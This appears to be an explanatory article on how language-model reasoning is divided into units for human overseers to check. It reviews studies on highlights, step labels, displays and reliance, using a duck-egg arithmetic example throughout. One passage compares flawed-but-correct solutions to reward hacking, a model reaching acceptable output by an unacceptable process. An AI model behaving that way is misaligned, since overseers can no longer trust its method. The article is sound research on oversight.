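# Choosing the unit of explanation for human oversight of language model reasoning

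## What is a unit of explanation, and why does its size matter?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. A single instance of this reasoning is a reasoning trace. Developers adopted the practice mainly because it makes answers more accurate, but people can also read the reasoning when they judge an answer.

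The overseer is the person who makes that judgment and accepts a model's output, rejects it or looks into it further. Overseers often do not see the trace. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from the reasoning representation, the form in which a user sees it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what looks like a summary and withhold the raw trace, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Somebody therefore has to decide how to divide the reasoning into units of explanation, the pieces that a reader checks as single items. A unit can be as small as a word or as large as a whole plan.

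### One wrong step in six forms

In one math problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. She has nine eggs left to sell, so she makes 18 dollars a day. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) records one model's reasoning on this problem: 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41, 2 × 41 = 82. Only the first step is wrong. There is no reason to multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, and the later steps follow from that mistake.

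The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems that many studies of this subject use. The model was LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which is weak by current standards and failed 72% of the test problems at its first attempt. An overseer could meet its reasoning in any of these forms:

| Unit | The reasoning in that form | What the reader judges |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words | The problem text, with highlights on "16", "three", "four" and "2" | Whether these words matter |
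| Sentence | "The ducks lay 16 eggs and Janet eats 3, so there are 48 eggs," and three more sentences | Whether each sentence is true and follows |
| Numbered step | 1. 16 × 3 = 48; 2. 48 − 3 = 45; 3. 45 − 4 = 41; 4. 2 × 41 = 82 | Whether each line is correct |
| Argument map | 16 laid + 3 eaten → 48 eggs; 48 eggs + 3 eaten → 45 left; 45 left + 4 baked → 41 to sell; 41 to sell + 2 dollars each → 82 dollars | Whether the claims support what they point to |
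| Plan | Multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, subtract the eggs eaten and baked, multiply by the price | Whether the approach fits the problem |
| Bare answer | 82 dollars | Whether the answer is right |

The highlights don't help here, because all four numbers matter and the error is in how the model used them. The numbered equations are all true, so checking their arithmetic doesn't reveal the error either. The sentence is more useful, because ducks that laid 16 eggs cannot have supplied 48, and the map puts those two figures next to each other. The plan shows the mistake before the reader has done any arithmetic. Even the bare answer can be checked quickly, since 16 eggs at 2 dollars each bring in at most 32 dollars.

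A different error would reverse much of this. If the model had set the problem up correctly but then written 13 − 4 = 8, a reader would see the slip at once in the numbered equations but find no fault in the plan, and the answer of 16 dollars would pass the test that 82 fails.

### Three demands that pull apart

An overseer can judge units of explanation by three criteria: checkability, faithfulness and coverage. A unit is checkable if a person can check it with the knowledge and time available. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the model's answer. The units provide coverage if checking all of them amounts to checking the conclusion, so that no error can go unnoticed between one unit and the next.

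Janet's four equations are highly checkable but have poor coverage. A child could confirm all four without discovering that the answer is wrong. Most of the wrong traces in Hegde's data (67.1%) also contained no false equation. Many of these correctly carried out a mistaken plan or solved a misread question. Hegde also built an automatic detector that judged traces by their internal consistency and wording. It flagged a smaller share of the traces with a wrong plan (12%) than of the correct traces (18.3%).

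Designers can improve coverage by including the reason for each operation in the step, but the explanation then takes longer to read. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had models write self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result. The responses were about three times as long as ordinary chains of thought.

Small units can be faithful to how the model works but hard to check. The model works token by token, yet nobody can say whether the token "3" is right or wrong on its own. A plan is easy to judge but may not describe what the model did. Hegde turned the duck trace into a small program and changed the price from 2 dollars to 5. The program then gives 205 dollars, but the model answered 450 when given the altered problem. With 32 eggs instead of 16, the program gives 178 and the model answered 72. These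 two mismatches on one problem are enough to show that a reader could check every line of the program without learning how the model would behave on the next problem. They do not reveal what the model was computing, a question that causal tests address more directly by altering the reasoning and observing the answer.

The bare answer has complete coverage by definition, but checking it usually means solving the problem, and it doesn't show how the model got there. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues examined 237 solutions to hard physics questions and found 24 that reached the correct answer through an error in reasoning. Those errors matter to an overseer who wants to know whether the method can be trusted elsewhere, but not to one who only wants the right number. Yeadon and colleagues compare these solutions to reward hacking, in which a model produces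 an acceptable output by an unacceptable process.

### Measuring whether people catch errors

A reader can pass a flawed trace or flag a sound one, so a single figure does not describe performance. The detection rate is the share of flawed traces that readers flag as flawed. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces that they flag. Someone who flags everything scores 100% on both. Yeadon and colleagues combine the two into balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound traces that pass:

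balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

Flagging everything gives 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing.

Localization is picking out the piece of the reasoning that contains the error. It needs an answer key, which is hard to write. Yeadon and colleagues defined the error's location as the earliest step that commits to a false claim, to avoid deciding which mistake damaged the answer most. When six annotators applied this scheme to 18 physics solutions, pairs of them agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 64.3% when a neighbouring step counted as a match.

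Unit size also affects the score. Picking one of Janet's four steps at random finds the error a quarter of the time. If the whole answer is the only unit, flagging it counts as locating the error, even though the reviewer has learned nothing about where the error is. Localization rates from studies that divide the text differently are therefore not directly comparable.

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both depend on whether the output is correct, while detection means finding errors in the reasoning. An overseer who accepts a correct answer without noticing its faulty derivation has missed an error but has not overrelied.

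Preference and stated trust measure none of these things. People can find an explanation clear, useful or reassuring without knowing whether the answer is right, and a single rating cannot separate missed errors from false alarms. Such ratings may partly reflect legibility (how easily a reader can follow the reasoning), but a wrong argument can also be easy to follow.

Studies that collected both kinds of data support this. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, some of it with planted errors. In the most popular format, preferred by 26% of participants, the model states a plan and then carries it out. Participants raised false alarms on 19.2% of the sound traces in that format and located 57.1% of the planted errors. With a plain chain of thought, which 22% preferred, they raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound traces and located 95.5% of the errors. In Schröppel's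 experiment, 80 people checked solutions to GSM8K problems. Those who saw self-contained steps rated them more useful and easier to use than the control group rated ordinary reasoning. They judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% in the control group, but the sample was too small to establish whether self-contained steps helped or hurt accuracy.

Palod and colleagues gave five groups of 25 people science and mathematics problems that they could not easily solve. Participants most often rated as helpful a one-sided case for the model's answer, written after the answer. But the group that saw it accepted 58% of the model's wrong answers, the highest rate of any group and slightly more than the 54.2% in the group that saw no explanation.

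### Verifiability

People can like an explanation that doesn't help them. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's recommendation. Their standard of success is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

Fok and Weld illustrate the argument with a maze. An AI reports that a route to the exit exists. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than searching for a route. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, a drawn route to one exit is just as easy to follow, but it covers too little to verify the answer. They conjecture that people would need to see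 the shortest routes to all three exits.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can improve a person's accuracy if the person can verify its answers perfectly. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* and the person working alone is right with probability *h*. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the remaining problems unaided, so their joint accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, or from 50% to 55%.

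Most explanations do not make mistakes easy to see. If a model gives a credible reason for a wrong answer, the reader may accept it. If it gives a bad reason for a right answer, the reader may reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experimental comparisons from earlier studies. Five used explanations that allowed verification, and all five achieved complementary performance. Another 21 neither allowed verification nor achieved complementary performance. The remaining three achieved it without allowing verification, but so did showing people the AI's recommendation and confidence score with no explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, and most of the failures involved highlighted words or lists of influential features, not written chains of reasoning.

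They also argue that, for a single isolated decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the AI reached its answer. A correct derivation of Janet's 18 dollars would let a reader confirm the answer even if the model had reached it another way. They accept that faithful explanations can help people debug a system or learn over time what it is good at. An overseer who has to predict a model's future behaviour needs faithfulness more than one who is checking a sum.

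### What explanations did to reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people respond to the explanations that chatbots give by default. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those 13. Participants said that explanations, contradictions within them, and sources had shaped their trust.

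The researchers preregistered the main experiment, fixing its design and analysis in advance. The participants were 308 adults in the United States, who each answered eight two-choice factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictitious model. Each response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without a supporting explanation, and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so the model was right half the time, but nobody told the participants this.

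| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first row because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions often sounded more plausible than the right ones.

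Explanations raised participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, as the verifiability argument predicts, since readers can check an answer against a linked source. The gains in accuracy were modest. Averaged over right and wrong answers, participants' accuracy was 44.5% with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both, while chance would give 50%. Their ratings did not separate good explanations from bad. Without sources, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

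Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened the sources and so could not check them. When the answer was wrong, participants who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open any. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may come from differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One defended the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Each figure looks unremarkable by itself, so a reader has to compare both with the claim to see the problem. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions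 arose naturally in only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the gap.

Kim and colleagues presented each explanation as a single paragraph and did not test other ways of dividing it, but their interviews suggest that the form matters. Nine of the 16 people who had thought aloud took ChatGPT's explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers, four of them because the explanations came step by step.

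## Do marks on words and phrases help people find errors?

Many tools colour or underline words or phrases in a model's output to show readers where to look. The easiest signal to obtain for choosing what to mark is the probability the model gave each token, based on the tokens before it. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating the transparency of language models, treats low probabilities as a sign that the model is more likely to be inventing something.

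### From a probability to a coloured word

A word often consists of several tokens, so a tool that colours whole words has to combine their probabilities. One way is to average the natural logarithms of the probabilities, take the exponential of that average and subtract the result from one:

uncertainty = 1 − exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

Suppose a word has three fragments with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, which average −0.341. The exponential of −0.341 is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is about 0.29. The tool colours the word if this figure is above a chosen threshold, or gives more uncertain words a darker shade. Without the averaging, the three probabilities would multiply to 0.36 and the uncertainty would be 0.64, so long words would look doubtful just because they have more fragments.

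A low probability means that the model had other plausible ways to continue, not that it made a mistake. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model naming a new variable in a program. Dozens of names would do, so each has a low probability, and a programmer may mistake the resulting highlight for a warning. The same problem arises in ordinary prose wherever several words would fit equally well.

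Errors can also have high probabilities. In the problem about Janet's ducks, the model wrongly multiplied the 16 eggs laid by the three eaten. After "16 × 3 =", a model that can multiply will give "48" a high probability. The mistake is the multiplication sign, but a model that has confidently misread the problem may give that a high probability too, which would leave the whole line unmarked.

### Marks based on the model's confidence

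Vasconcelos and colleagues tested such highlights in 2022 with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Thirty programmers from one large technology company each worked on three short Python tasks, with ten minutes per task and a flawed Codex solution to start from. One solution had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a generation probability below 0.694, and one had highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably need to change. The researchers chose this last set by asking other programmers to correct the same solutions and marking the tokens that at least four out of six had edited. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same amount of text.

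| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Share of tests that the code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | n/a | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers worked significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with those based on generation probability. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, so the study shows a gain in speed but not in finding errors. Highlights based on generation probability had no measurable benefit over plain code. They often fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", and in one solution they missed a wrong function name and several invalid keywords.

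Even the likely-edit result is a best case, because the highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code. A general tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. If it relied on past edits, it would also miss the kinds of error that programmers tend to overlook.

In interviews, the programmers objected to marks that were too many or too coarse. One ignored the generation-probability highlights as noise, and another did not want to see "a sea of color". But a single score for the whole solution did not help them locate an error, and some suggested marking lines or blocks of code that do one job. Several assumed that code without a highlight was right, which is risky because highlights cannot mark missing code. In one task, deleting a single highlighted zero made the code pass the tests but left a special case unhandled. Programmers in all three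 conditions made this mistake at similar rates. The three who made it with likely-edit highlights submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, sooner than those who made it in the other conditions, and may have relied too much on the highlights.

Speech transcription provides a cleaner test, since each word either matches the recording or doesn't. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, first checked the confidence scores of nine speech recognition systems. They flagged words that scored below a threshold and chose the best threshold for each transcript, which requires already knowing the errors. Even so, only about half of the flagged words were errors, and about half of the errors were not flagged. Words that a system had left out had no score.

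Kuhn and colleagues then had 36 native German speakers correct transcripts while listening to the audio, without replaying it. Participants reduced the error rate by 47% without highlights, by 48% with highlights on about 4% of the words, and by 45% with highlights on 13% to 21%. These differences are well within chance. When highlights were sparse, participants were more likely to change a highlighted word than an unhighlighted one, so the marks directed their attention, but they didn't improve the transcripts. Participants also didn't find the interface more efficient. People with time to replay the audio might benefit more from the marks, although the scores behind them would be no more accurate.

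Neither task involved following an argument. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) came closer by asking 400 people to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers compared unmodified advice with three other versions: one with uncertain tokens highlighted, one with a disclaimer and one that left the answer implicit.

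These changes tended to make people follow less of the advice, both wrong and right. Highlighting had the smallest effect on reliance of the three, and it made people's impressions of the advice worse. Only the disclaimer helped people tell when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting may have done little there because errors in LSAT answers are usually about whether a conclusion follows, which readers can't judge from a single word.

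### Marks based on facts

Other designs compare the output with a source and mark each span (a continuous stretch of text, such as a phrase) by how well the source supports it. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested colour marks of this kind in two experiments with 208 people. In the first, 104 IBM employees saw an answer about Beyoncé's films next to a source text they were to treat as true. The researchers wrote the answer themselves, made about half of it wrong, and scored each part by hand from 0 (red) to 1 (green).

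Participants compared colours on everything, colours only on parts that scored below 0.5, and numerical scores, with each design applied to single terms and to phrases. One wrong name turned only that name red when single terms were marked, but lowered the score of the whole phrase when phrases were marked. In both experiments, participants liked colours on every phrase best. They said this design made the answer easier to check than plain text, and showing the scores raised their trust.

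Do and colleagues measured ratings and did not test whether anyone found more errors. The scores they wrote by hand were more reliable than an automatic system's would be, and participants always saw the plain version first. Half of the answer was wrong, so higher trust is not obviously a good result, although people may have trusted the system more because it showed its mistakes.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared several ways of handling doubtful content in an experiment with 148 people. Trust was higher when the interface left the content out or made it vague than with the other strategies, and people thought the answers were just as good. That may suit someone who wants a dependable answer, but an overseer cannot check a claim that the interface has removed. The study's results also concern trust, not whether people found errors.

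Readers also disagree about what a confidence mark means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence indicators for whole answers. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of it that was right. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In a later experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one conversation. The average accuracy rating was only slightly higher among people who saw a high-confidence indicator than among those who saw a low-confidence one (3.77 against 3.62), and the indicator affected ratings of right and wrong answers similarly. The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether people would have caught more errors. One interviewee suggested marking the specific part of an answer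 that was uncertain.

### Linking the answer to the question

Highlights can also connect each part of a solution to the fact it uses. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had models repeat the question with its key facts tagged, then tag the phrases in their reasoning that relied on those facts. The interface showed the tags as coloured highlights, so a reader could trace a number in the solution back to the question.

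Sixty-three students each judged ten solutions to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the solutions in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the solutions with highlights, and others saw the same text without them. With highlights, students took an average of 47 seconds per solution instead of 62, and they accepted 84.5% of the correct answers, compared with 78.8% without. But they rejected 54.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 72.2% without. Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, fell from 75.5% to 69.7%.

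Individual scores varied widely and each group had only about 30 people, so the gain on correct answers could easily be due to chance. The loss on wrong answers is three times as large and harder to attribute to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so the highlights could still raise overall accuracy. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, the gain on right answers outweighs the loss on wrong ones when 5.7*p* is greater than 17.4(1 − *p*), or when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Many models are more accurate than that on school arithmetic. But people using the highlights would still accept 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%, so the highlights are a poor choice for an overseer whose main job is to stop wrong answers.

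Janet's problem suggests why this happens. A highlighted version could link the "16" and the "3" in "16 × 3 = 48" to the eggs laid and the eggs eaten. Both links would be correct, so the faulty step would look well supported.

### Marks that come with a reason

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tried to make marks more useful by giving a reason for each one. Their system, trained on about 7,000 pieces of text that another model had checked with web searches, estimates how likely each part of an answer is to be supported by facts. It marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as pairs of statements that may conflict. It then ranks these by priority and explains what might be wrong with each.

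Eighteen people used U-Lens on one long answer and a simpler interface on another. The simpler interface labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The answers were biographies, accounts of events or scientific explanations. Participants could check only five items in each answer before passing it on to an imaginary teammate.

U-Lens helped participants work faster and choose what to check. They finished in 22.3 minutes with U-Lens and 28.8 minutes with the sentence labels. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on items without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. After checking, they judged 72.5% of the items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance. The figures cover only the items that participants chose to check, so they don't show how many errors remained in the rest of the text.

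The study doesn't establish that smaller marks caused the improvement, because U-Lens also added the ranking and the explanations. An experiment with medical questions more directly compares uncertainty shown for tokens, relations and whole outputs.

Thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. But six worried that it broke up their reading or made them neglect the unmarked text. One said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence." The programmers who took unmarked code to be correct could miss errors in the same way.

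### What a phrase can carry

A mark on a phrase works best when the phrase is itself the claim. Before designing U-Lens, Mei and colleagues watched 12 people read long answers. When these readers doubted a name, date, number or place, they usually searched the web, because such details were quick to look up. Citations can be checked in the same way. Do and colleagues mention lawyers whom judges reprimanded for citing court cases that a model had made up. A red mark on the name of such a case would have shown them what to look up.

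Other doubts are about whether two pieces of text are consistent. One of the 12 readers noticed that an answer about astronomy said something was observed in 1054, then said it was first detected in 1968. As with the population figures for Brazil and South America, the reader could see the possible conflict only by comparing the two statements. U-Lens can mark both statements, but it needs an explanation to show how they are related.

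A bad inference is even harder to mark, because every phrase in it can be accurate. Factuality colouring could turn all of "16 × 3 = 48" green even if multiplying is the wrong step. A tool could mark the multiplication sign red, but the reader would still have to judge the whole step against the problem to decide what the line is meant to calculate and whether multiplying does that.

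## How well do people find the faulty step in written reasoning?

A step is usually large enough to contain an inference, so a reader can ask whether it follows from what came before. But researchers have no standard way to divide a trace into steps, and the division affects what the reader has to judge.

### Cutting a trace into steps

The simplest method is to treat every sentence as a step. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, divided 13 long traces this way and got 2,030 sentences. Only 1,171 made a checkable claim. The other 42% included remarks such as "Let us consider this approach", which are neither right nor wrong.

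Other researchers split solutions into steps at line breaks, so the size of a step depends on how the model lays out its text. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when they built *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which experts located the first error. Some solutions had so many breaks that single steps were logically incomplete, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. The researchers removed all the breaks and had a language model insert new ones. The model was supposed to leave the wording alone but changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, so they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

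Developers can also train or instruct a model to write each step on its own line. This makes the text easy to divide, but the model still determines how much goes into each line.

In Janet's problem, a reader shown the line "16 × 3 = 48" has only a multiplication to check. If the line begins with "Janet eats three of the 16 eggs, so", the reader can also check whether multiplying makes sense.

### The labels in PRM800K

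In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) published an early large collection of human judgments about reasoning steps. They hired people to label solutions to competition mathematics problems written by a model based on GPT-4. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions.

Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution, and every other step was negative. Under these instructions, "16 × 3 = 48" in Janet's problem should get a negative label even though the equation is true, because the step is unreasonable in context. The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps.

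At first, labellers compared several continuations at each step, but they spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. For about 95% of the data, they instead read a complete solution and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. Someone who doesn't know the right answer has to find a mistake to establish that a solution is wrong, so locating the first one adds little work. The rule also made the comparison with feedback on whole solutions fairer, because the step labels added only the location of the first mistake.

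The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a test of 30 questions. The researchers kept testing them during the work and removed those whose labelling quality fell too far.

Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, a program that scores solutions, and trained another only on whether final answers were right. Each model then chose the best of 100 candidate solutions to each question from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Because the two models had been trained on different sets of solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical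 solutions. Training on step labels again gave better results, although those labels came from the larger step-trained model instead of people.

These results show that step labels are useful for training, but not how often a person finds the faulty step. A reward model can learn from hundreds of thousands of labels even if some are wrong, but an overseer judging a single trace has no other labels to make up for a mistake.

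### Do experts agree on the faulty step?

Zheng and colleagues gave each solution in *ProcessBench* to three people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, who had to find the earliest error or say there was none. If the three disagreed, the researchers brought in one or two more experts to get three matching answers. The table shows how often the first three agreed.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
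|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH, competition problems | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH, also olympiad level | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement is harder to reach on flawed solutions, where the experts have to choose the same step as well as notice that something is wrong. The table also overstates agreement, because it covers only the solutions that the researchers kept. They discarded about 30%, nearly all because no three of the five experts agreed. The experts also had reference solutions, which an overseer usually won't have. The researchers provided these because the experts had become hesitant when they weren't sure how to solve a problem.

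Some disagreements are about what counts as an error, such as whether a true but unjustified step is one. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes an automatic checker trained to flag the first unjustified step, whereas *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of the gap between its checker's verdicts and the *ProcessBench* labels, but doesn't test the idea.

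Steps after the first error cause even more trouble. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), human annotators agreed on 87.3% of step labels. That sounds high, but the great majority of steps belonged to one class, so annotators would often have agreed by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

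The annotators' kappa was 0.42, which implies that they would have agreed on about 78% of steps by chance alone. Most of their disagreements were about steps that followed an initial mistake.

Janet's second line, "48 − 3 = 45", is such a step, because it subtracts correctly from a wrong number. The question doesn't arise in PRM800K and *ProcessBench*, because their labels stop at the first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marks every step derived from a mistake as wrong, so Janet's solution would have four wrong steps instead of one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models handle altered versions of familiar puzzles, has a separate label for inherited errors. Its pairs of evaluators agreed 89% to 93% of the time, but this figure isn't corrected for chance, so it can't show whether the extra label helped.

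Careful labelling is also slow. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work, including three rounds of review, to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. That comes to about 16 minutes per step, or two and a half hours per solution, even though the annotators had the official solutions.

The more steps annotators judge, the more chances they have to disagree. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), two annotators disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of responses, about whether the reasoning was complete in 5.0%, and about whether the final answer was correct in 0.3%.

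### Four displays of the same reasoning

Even when an error's location is clear, readers may find it more easily in some displays than in others. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested four displays with 129 undergraduates from two American universities. They excluded four whose average time per question was under 20 seconds or over 400, leaving 125.

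Each participant used one display to judge ten solutions to GSM8K problems, with no time limit. The solutions had four to seven steps. One was sound, and each of the other nine had a different type of planted error:

- a wrong calculation
- a miscount
- a wrong value taken from the problem
- a contradictory step
- a missing step
- invented information
- a wrong unit conversion
- a wrong operator, such as adding instead of subtracting
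- a wrong formula

Participants who judged a solution incorrect had to type in the step where the error occurred.

The plain-text display showed the whole solution as ordinary paragraphs. The second showed the text one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. The third turned each step into a line of pseudo-code (simplified program code), and the fourth drew the quantities as boxes joined by operations.

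| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays beat plain text on verdicts and on identifying the faulty step, although the one-step display's advantage was only narrowly statistically significant. The differences in verdicts among the three could be due to chance, and no two displays differed significantly in time taken. Zhou and colleagues print the same overall test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, which is probably a mistake, but they report separate figures for the tests comparing individual displays.

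The percentages of correct verdicts need some care. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a participant who flagged all of them would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. If *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate, then:

correct verdicts = 0.9*D* + 0.1(1 − *F*)

With plain text, *D* must lie between 70.6%, if nobody flagged the sound solution, and 81.7%, if everybody did. With the graph, the range is 84.0% to 95.1%. These ranges don't overlap, so people using the graph detected more errors than people using plain text, whatever the false-alarm rates were. The ranges for the other two displays overlap the plain-text range. Each person saw only one sound solution, or about 31 per display, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. An overseer whose model is usually right would need to know much more about them.

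The results by error type don't show which display suits which error. Accuracy did not differ significantly between displays for any of the nine types, though it tended to be higher with the interactive ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit extends across types of error. But each person saw only one error of each type, which left about 31 judgments per type for each display, too few to rule out sizeable differences. The task also fits missing steps poorly, because participants had to type in the number of the faulty step and an absent step has no number. An 800-person study of omissions examines that kind of error more directly.

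### Layout, colour or summary?

Unlike the plain text, all three interactive displays put the problem on the left and the reasoning on the right, so readers didn't have to scroll between them. They also added a short summary of the problem's key quantities and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. The experiment compared plain text with displays that combined all these features, so it cannot show how much each one contributed.

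Comparing the interactive displays with each other comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning's form. They presented the reasoning as text, code or a graph and shared their other features, except that the code display didn't reveal the reasoning one step at a time. But the differences in results between these displays could be due to chance.

Participants rated the features after the task. The table shows how many gave each feature a neutral or positive rating.

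| Feature | One step at a time | Pseudo-code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two panels | 79% | 74% | 85% |
| Problem summary | 74% | 69% | 85% |
| Consistent colours | 74% | 81% | 85% |
| Steps shown one at a time | 82% | 57% | 97% |

These ratings show what people liked or didn't mind, not what helped them find errors. Colour is a particularly doubtful explanation for the improvement, because in the earlier experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, coloured links between question and solution made people reject fewer wrong answers. The summary may matter more, because it gives the reader an independent list of values to compare with the reasoning, but nobody has tested it separately.

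### Length and the final conclusion

A designer could also make reasoning easier to check by shortening it. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people, mostly working professionals, to judge 15 responses from GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions. Each response contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers added an error to the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged.

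In one question, participants read a statement that free speech is essential to democracy today and a proposed assumption that free speech hadn't always been important to democracy. GPT-5 correctly explained that the assumption isn't necessary because the statement doesn't depend on any claim about history. A flawed response of this kind would give a similar analysis but conclude that the assumption is necessary.

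The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |
| Right conclusion | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) |

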